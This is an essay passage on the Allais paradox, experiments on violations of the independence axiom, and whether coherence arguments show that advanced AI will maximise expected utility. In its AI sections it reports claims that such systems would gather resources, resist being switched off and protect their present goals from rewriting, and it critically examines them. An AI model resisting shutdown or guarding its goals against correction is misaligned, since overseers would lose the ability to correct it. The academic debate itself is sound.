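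| Rule | Violations | Left both alone | Dropped the rule | Changed gambles to fit | Changed, but still inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The first row is the best evidence that people do as Savage did. When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their choices and independence, they changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule. The gap was wider across all six axioms, at 47% for changing choices and 13% for giving up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

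For independence, however, the comparison with the opposite rule weakens that conclusion. Online, people who had endorsed the opposite rule changed their gambles to match it exactly as often as people who had endorsed independence. In the laboratory the two rates differed, but not significantly. Some of the apparent respect for independence may therefore be a willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

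The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores did so in 27% and 30% of cases. These results are not what one would expect if more careful thinking led people to Savage's conclusion, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are hard to interpret.

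Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to compare the axioms. They agree that people say they want to follow all six, but they find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They find no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of the more demanding axioms even when someone points it out.

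### Why the experiments disagree

Of the tested rules, branch independence is the closest to what Savage applied to his tickets. Under this rule, if two gambles share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another in both gambles should not change which one a person prefers. Savage's tickets 12 to 100 carry such a shared payoff. Neither the independence axiom nor a general argument about rationality is quite what he applied.

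The results for branch independence differ sharply between the two studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck had 22 violations by people who had endorsed the rule. In 55% of them the person changed their choices to comply, and in none did anyone simply drop the rule. Herweg and colleagues tested the rule and three other axioms on 237 people in Bonn. They called a violation a mistake if the person later changed their choices to comply and ended up endorsing the rule, and intentional if the person went on violating the rule and ended up not endorsing it. Of the violations that fit one of these definitions, about 70% were intentional across all four axioms, and 90.6% (58 of 64) were intentional for branch independence.

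Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had endorsed a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who disliked the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues let everyone revise. When they reanalysed only the people who had endorsed branch independence at the outset, the intentional share fell from 90.6% to 62.5%, which is not significantly different from an even split. Both approaches are defensible, because the narrower group resembles Savage, who had accepted the principle before his choices violated it, and the wider group is the right one for asking whether people in general accept the principle.

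The way the experimenters presented the rules probably mattered too. In Ohio, 82% of participants endorsed branch independence, compared with 40% in Bonn. Nielsen and Rehbeck had mixed the axioms with their opposites and some meaningless rules, and critics suspect that this made the axioms look better than they would have alone. Participants who see only an abstract rule are also given no reason to break it, whereas Humphrey and Kruse's participants could read Allais's reason for doing so, applied to the gambles in front of them.

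Seeing the tickets is evidently not enough to make people reason about them as Savage did, though what Dietrich and colleagues say about his approval of the ticket table might suggest that the display matters most. Herweg and colleagues tested the effect of the display. Their main participants saw which numbers would bring which prize under each option, so they could compare the options number by number. A further 112 people saw only prizes and probabilities, as in Ohio. With the numbered display, 52% of people at least once chose a gamble that was worse by the third of Allais's own requirements, the one about chances of reaching each level of winnings, while nobody did with the plain lists. But people stood by their violations of branch independence about as often under either display. Under the plain lists, 86.5% of the classifiable violations were intentional.

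Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer to Savage's experience by showing people where their own answers conflicted and letting them resolve the conflict, without presenting an axiom. Their survey asked about investing for retirement and described the same decision in different ways. Herweg and colleagues report that, after seeing a simple and a two-stage version together, people on average revised their choices towards what independence requires. This favours Savage, but the choices were hypothetical, and someone can accept that two descriptions give the same gamble without accepting that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant.

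In all these experiments, people who change nothing are hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 47% of their conflicts over independence in the laboratory unresolved, and there are signs that they were getting tired, since they left more conflicts unresolved towards the end. In Bonn, only 29% of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the rule. In the rest, the person declined the rule at both the start and the end, which could mean that they had a settled disagreement with it or that they never saw the point of the coloured circles.

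## What does the episode imply for coherence arguments about AI?

Savage offered expected utility as a standard that people could hold themselves to, but some AI researchers use it to predict how machines will behave. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system will come to maximise expected utility, whatever its designers intended, because any other way of choosing would work against the system's own aims. This coherence argument matters to them because they expect such a system to pursue its aims single-mindedly, gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off.

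If the coherence argument is right, capable AI systems won't show the Allais pattern in their choices. Savage is a good test case because he was a very capable reasoner who showed the pattern and then corrected his choices.

### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument at a conference in March 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) held that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation, losing resources and gaining nothing by its own values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles.

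Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the same case at length. For Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the fault in such behaviour is that the agent follows a dominated strategy, one that does worse by the agent's own values than another strategy it could have followed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument but states it clearly. In outline, Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives it as follows:

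1. Unless an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales examines a very similar argument, framed in terms of a series of trades that guarantees a loss, and traces it to Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

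Omohundro described two ways a system might become coherent. Rivals may exploit its inconsistencies until it removes them or has nothing left, or the system may examine itself and remove them. He thought self-examination was more thorough, because markets and natural selection act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A system that can rewrite itself would look for every weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

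### Would an AI system correct itself as Savage did?

Savage's correction is a human example of the self-examination that Omohundro had in mind, since nobody had taken any money from him.

But Savage's case shows only that a capable reasoner can revise his choices to fit P2. He had accepted P2 before he saw the gambles, and he built a theory on it. When experimenters gave his argument to people without that commitment, about half of those who had made the Allais choices kept them. An AI system with the risk-weighted preferences Buchak describes might examine those preferences and find nothing to correct, because a single rule produces both of its choices.

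A system that did accept the sure-thing principle could still correct itself in either direction. Yudkowsky advises people facing Allais's choices to picture how much the smaller prize would improve their lives, and then how much the rest of the larger prize would add. In his version, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, they should choose the riskier option both times if the further $4 million is worth at least a ninth as much to them as the first million, and the safer option both times if it is worth less. For Savage's gambles, the fraction is a tenth. This comparison restates Savage's subsidiary decision and is just as much a matter of taste, so the coherence argument cannot predict how cautious a corrected system would be.

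Another of Omohundro's arguments implies that an AI system would be less likely to make Savage's correction. He expected AI systems to protect their present goals because they would judge any change to themselves by those goals, and a system with different goals would usually do badly by that measure. Suppose a system has the second set of risk-weighted preferences from the earlier table, which reproduced all three of Savage's preferences. It knows that it will face one of his two situations and that, before choosing, it will learn whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. The table below shows how it would score three possible rewrites of itself by its current preferences.

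| Rewrite | Result in Situation 1 | Result in Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility, preferring the gift | Gamble 1 (1) | Gamble 3 (0.055) |
| Maximise expected utility, preferring the risk | Gamble 2 (0.95) | Gamble 4 (0.10) |
| Keep its preferences and carry out its plans | Gamble 1 (1) | Gamble 4 (0.10) |

The last rewrite is at least as good as the others in both situations. So by its present preferences, the system should make itself stick to its plans and keep the Allais pattern. Omohundro could reply that an attitude to risk is a way of pursuing goals, not a goal, so a system should be willing to improve it. But Buchak and Savage disagree about whether expected utility would be an improvement.

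### Two pennies

The coherence argument does not depend on the system being persuaded, however, if the Allais pattern reliably costs it money. Yudkowsky (2008), in a blog post called *The Allais Paradox*, tried to show that it does, with these gambles:

| | Prize | Chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | 100% |
| 1B | $27,000 | 33 in 34 |
| 2A | $24,000 | 34% |
| 2B | $27,000 | 33% |

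Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, and again no utilities fit both preferences. The structure differs slightly from Savage's. Playing 2A is equivalent to having a 34% chance of playing 1A, and playing 2B to having a 34% chance of playing 1B. The choice between 1A and 1B therefore corresponds to Savage's subsidiary decision, and the choice between 2A and 2B corresponds to his Situation 2.

Yudkowsky's game starts at noon, when a hundred-sided die is rolled. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. If the switch is at A, the agent gets $24,000. If it is at B, the agent gets $27,000 unless a 34-sided die shows 34. The switch starts at A.

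Before noon the agent in effect holds 2A. It prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, so the agent now holds 1B. It prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

| | Die shows more than 34 | Die shows 34 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | $0 | $24,000 |
| Pay to move it, then pay to move it back | $0 less 1¢ | $24,000 less 2¢ |
| Pay to move it and leave it there | $0 less 1¢ | 33-in-34 chance of $27,000, less 1¢ |

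An agent that moves the switch and then moves it back ends up poorer than if it had left the switch alone, however the dice land, so this strategy is dominated. A larger fee would make the loss more serious.

Yudkowsky's game doesn't take money from every agent that violates independence. An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² never has his pair of preferences, because 0.33²/0.34² = (33/34)². Taking money from this agent requires a game based on Savage's Situation 1, where tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 under either gamble. The agent starts with Gamble 2 and pays a penny to switch to Gamble 1. If the organiser then announces that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, the agent prefers Gamble 2 and pays another penny to switch back.

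### What the pennies depend on

Both games work only on an agent that does not foresee its own change of mind. One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that they wouldn't pay to move the switch in the first place, knowing they would move it back after noon. That saves both pennies, but it leaves the agent with 2A when it would rather have 2B. Such an agent would pay someone to lock the switch at B, as Buchak's agent was willing to pay $1,000 to be held to its plan. In a comment on the essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), Thornley points out that philosophers usually count this as a money pump too, since the agent pays for something it could have had for free.

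The games also assume consequentialism, meaning that once the die has landed, the agent considers only what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom* rejects this assumption, following the philosopher Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and carries it out without reconsidering. In Yudkowsky's game, it pays one penny, leaves the switch at B, and has the 33% chance of $27,000 that it wanted. The last row of the table is not dominated, because the agent may win $27,000.

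Gustafsson answers this, as Thornley summarises in the same comment. If the resolute agent still prefers the certain $24,000 at 12:01, it is acting against its own preference, which looks irrational. If it no longer prefers the $24,000, it has changed its preferences, so this doesn't justify its original ones.

The essay's reply, which is close to Machina's, is that the agent's preference was always about the whole plan, including the part of the draw that is over, so at 12:01 it has no contrary preference to suppress or change. This avoids Gustafsson's dilemma, but a lone gambler still seems to lack the kind of reason to look back that the mother in Machina's example had.

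An AI system might have a better reason than the gambler to keep to its plans. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if convinced that they will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so a driver who is a good judge of character will leave behind a traveller who considers only future gains. A system whose code or past behaviour others can inspect could often be in the traveller's position, and would do better if it kept to its plans.

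Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, drew a stronger conclusion in a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes. He held that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about a possible world once they observe that they are not in it. He thought this was a mistake, and concluded that the concept of maximising expected utility was also a mistake. The hitchhiker case doesn't support going that far, because the traveller has a reason to keep to a plan but can still choose the plan by expected utility. Agents that keep to their plans can have the Allais pattern without losing by it, but this gives them no reason to have it.

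### Planning for more than one gamble

A system that keeps to its plans may also show the Allais pattern less often than its preferences suggest. For example, if a fair coin will decide whether the system with the second set of risk-weighted preferences faces Savage's Situation 1 or Situation 2, it has to plan for both, and it can score each complete plan by Buchak's formula.

| Plan | Chance of at least $500,000 | Chance of $2,500,000 | Score |
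|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles 1 and 3 | 55.5% | 0% | 0.2775 |
| Gambles 1 and 4 | 55% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Gambles 2 and 3 | 55% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Gambles 2 and 4 | 54.5% | 10% | 0.3225 |

The system now prefers the risky gamble in both situations, as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would. It had preferred Gamble 1 because that gamble guaranteed a fortune, but once the coin is part of the plan, no option guarantees one. Any system that plans for its whole future is in much the same position, because it faces other risks besides each gamble it takes.

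Stuart Armstrong argued for a more general result in 2009. *On The Independence Axiom* reports his conclusion that, without the independence axiom, an agent facing many separate gambles of limited size should increasingly treat them as if only their averages mattered. This seems to me a better defence of the coherence argument's prediction than the two pennies, because it applies even to agents that nobody can money-pump.

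The essay objects that Armstrong's result requires gains to add up, whereas investment gains compound, so one large loss shrinks all later gains. The result also fails for a single gamble large enough to outweigh the rest of the plan. An AI system could therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser in everyday choices but depart from expected utility when the stakes are highest.

### Would competition remove the Allais pattern?

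Yudkowsky's game needs an opponent who knows the agent's preferences, controls the switch, and offers each trade at the right moment. One reader of his post called such money pumps contrived and said they never happen in the real world. An agent can also lose money without an opponent, as when a firm signs a contract and then pays to cancel it. But a system that noticed itself paying twice could stop paying for the first change, which is much less drastic than adopting the independence axiom.

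*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, argues that even if every agent that departs from expected utility is exploitable, it doesn't follow that an AI system will be driven to become a maximiser. Omohundro accepted that real agents can be only approximately rational, because full rationality takes too much computation. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that a system much more intelligent than people may look coherent to them because they can't spot its remaining inconsistencies. That is plausible for mistakes in calculation, but the Allais pattern is visible in two simple choices.

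Competition also doesn't favour agents just because they maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any share of its money at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time. An agent whose utility equals the amount of money it has will bet everything every time, and after ten rounds it has a 99.4% chance of being broke. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its money will bet a fifth each time and will probably grow richer. Both agents obey the independence axiom. An agent that violated the axiom but bet modestly would usually outlast the first agent.

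### Is there a theorem behind the first premise?

Writers on AI often support the first premise by appealing to "coherence theorems". Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that derives expected utility from avoiding dominated strategies alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes independence, so it cannot be a reason to accept independence. Thornley traces Omohundro's treatment of the axiom to a 1987 paper by Green, which assumes all the other axioms and, Green says, gives independence "only a qualified bolstering".

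Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not theorems themselves. He names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. In Thornley's statement of it, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. This does not rule out the Allais pattern, because neither of Savage's first choices is dominated. Gamble 1 pays more than Gamble 2 on ticket 1, and Gamble 4 pays more than Gamble 3 on tickets 2 to 11. Wald's theorem implies that some probabilities would justify each choice, but they need not be the lottery's actual probabilities.

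Thornley's main objection concerns a different axiom, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness, so it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley also shows that such an agent can avoid losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

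That policy resembles resolute choice, but it is easier to defend. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent with incomplete preferences never has to act against a preference to follow the policy. An agent with the Allais pattern that keeps to its plan may have to refuse $24,000 that it would now rather have, unless its preferences depend on risks it has already borne, as Machina's account allows. Avoiding losses is therefore harder to reconcile with violating independence than with violating completeness.

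A commenter on Thornley's essay agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition but thought the definition odd, since any plain-English description of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. The complete class theorem does connect domination with expected utility for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. The commenter also said that coherence theorems alone cannot show that AI is dangerous, because one must first argue that AI systems will have goals.

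### What an expected-utility maximiser would do

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued for that last point. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his reasoning. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other, so any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. An agent that only twitches, for example, may be maximising the utility of twitching. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility is therefore not enough to conclude that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense, let alone that it will resist being switched off.

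The freedom to redescribe outcomes also undermines the argument from the two pennies, which an agent pays to move the switch to B and back. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a traveller who pays an airline to fly away and then pays it again to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The agent might likewise value having had the switch at B for a few minutes. Counting that as part of the outcome removes the conflict with expected utility, just as treating "nothing, after refusing a sure fortune" as different from plain "nothing" does. The independence axiom therefore excludes the Allais pattern only if the system cares about the money and not about how it got it.

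In the piece with the airline example, Katja Grace nevertheless argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. In practice, such a force might come from training. Developers train AI systems to get results, such as finished tasks or money earned, and by those measures two wasted pennies are a loss even if the system valued the detour. But a system that lost the Allais pattern under this pressure would be conforming to its developers' measure of success, whereas Savage gave up his preference for Gamble 4 because it conflicted with a standard he himself had accepted.
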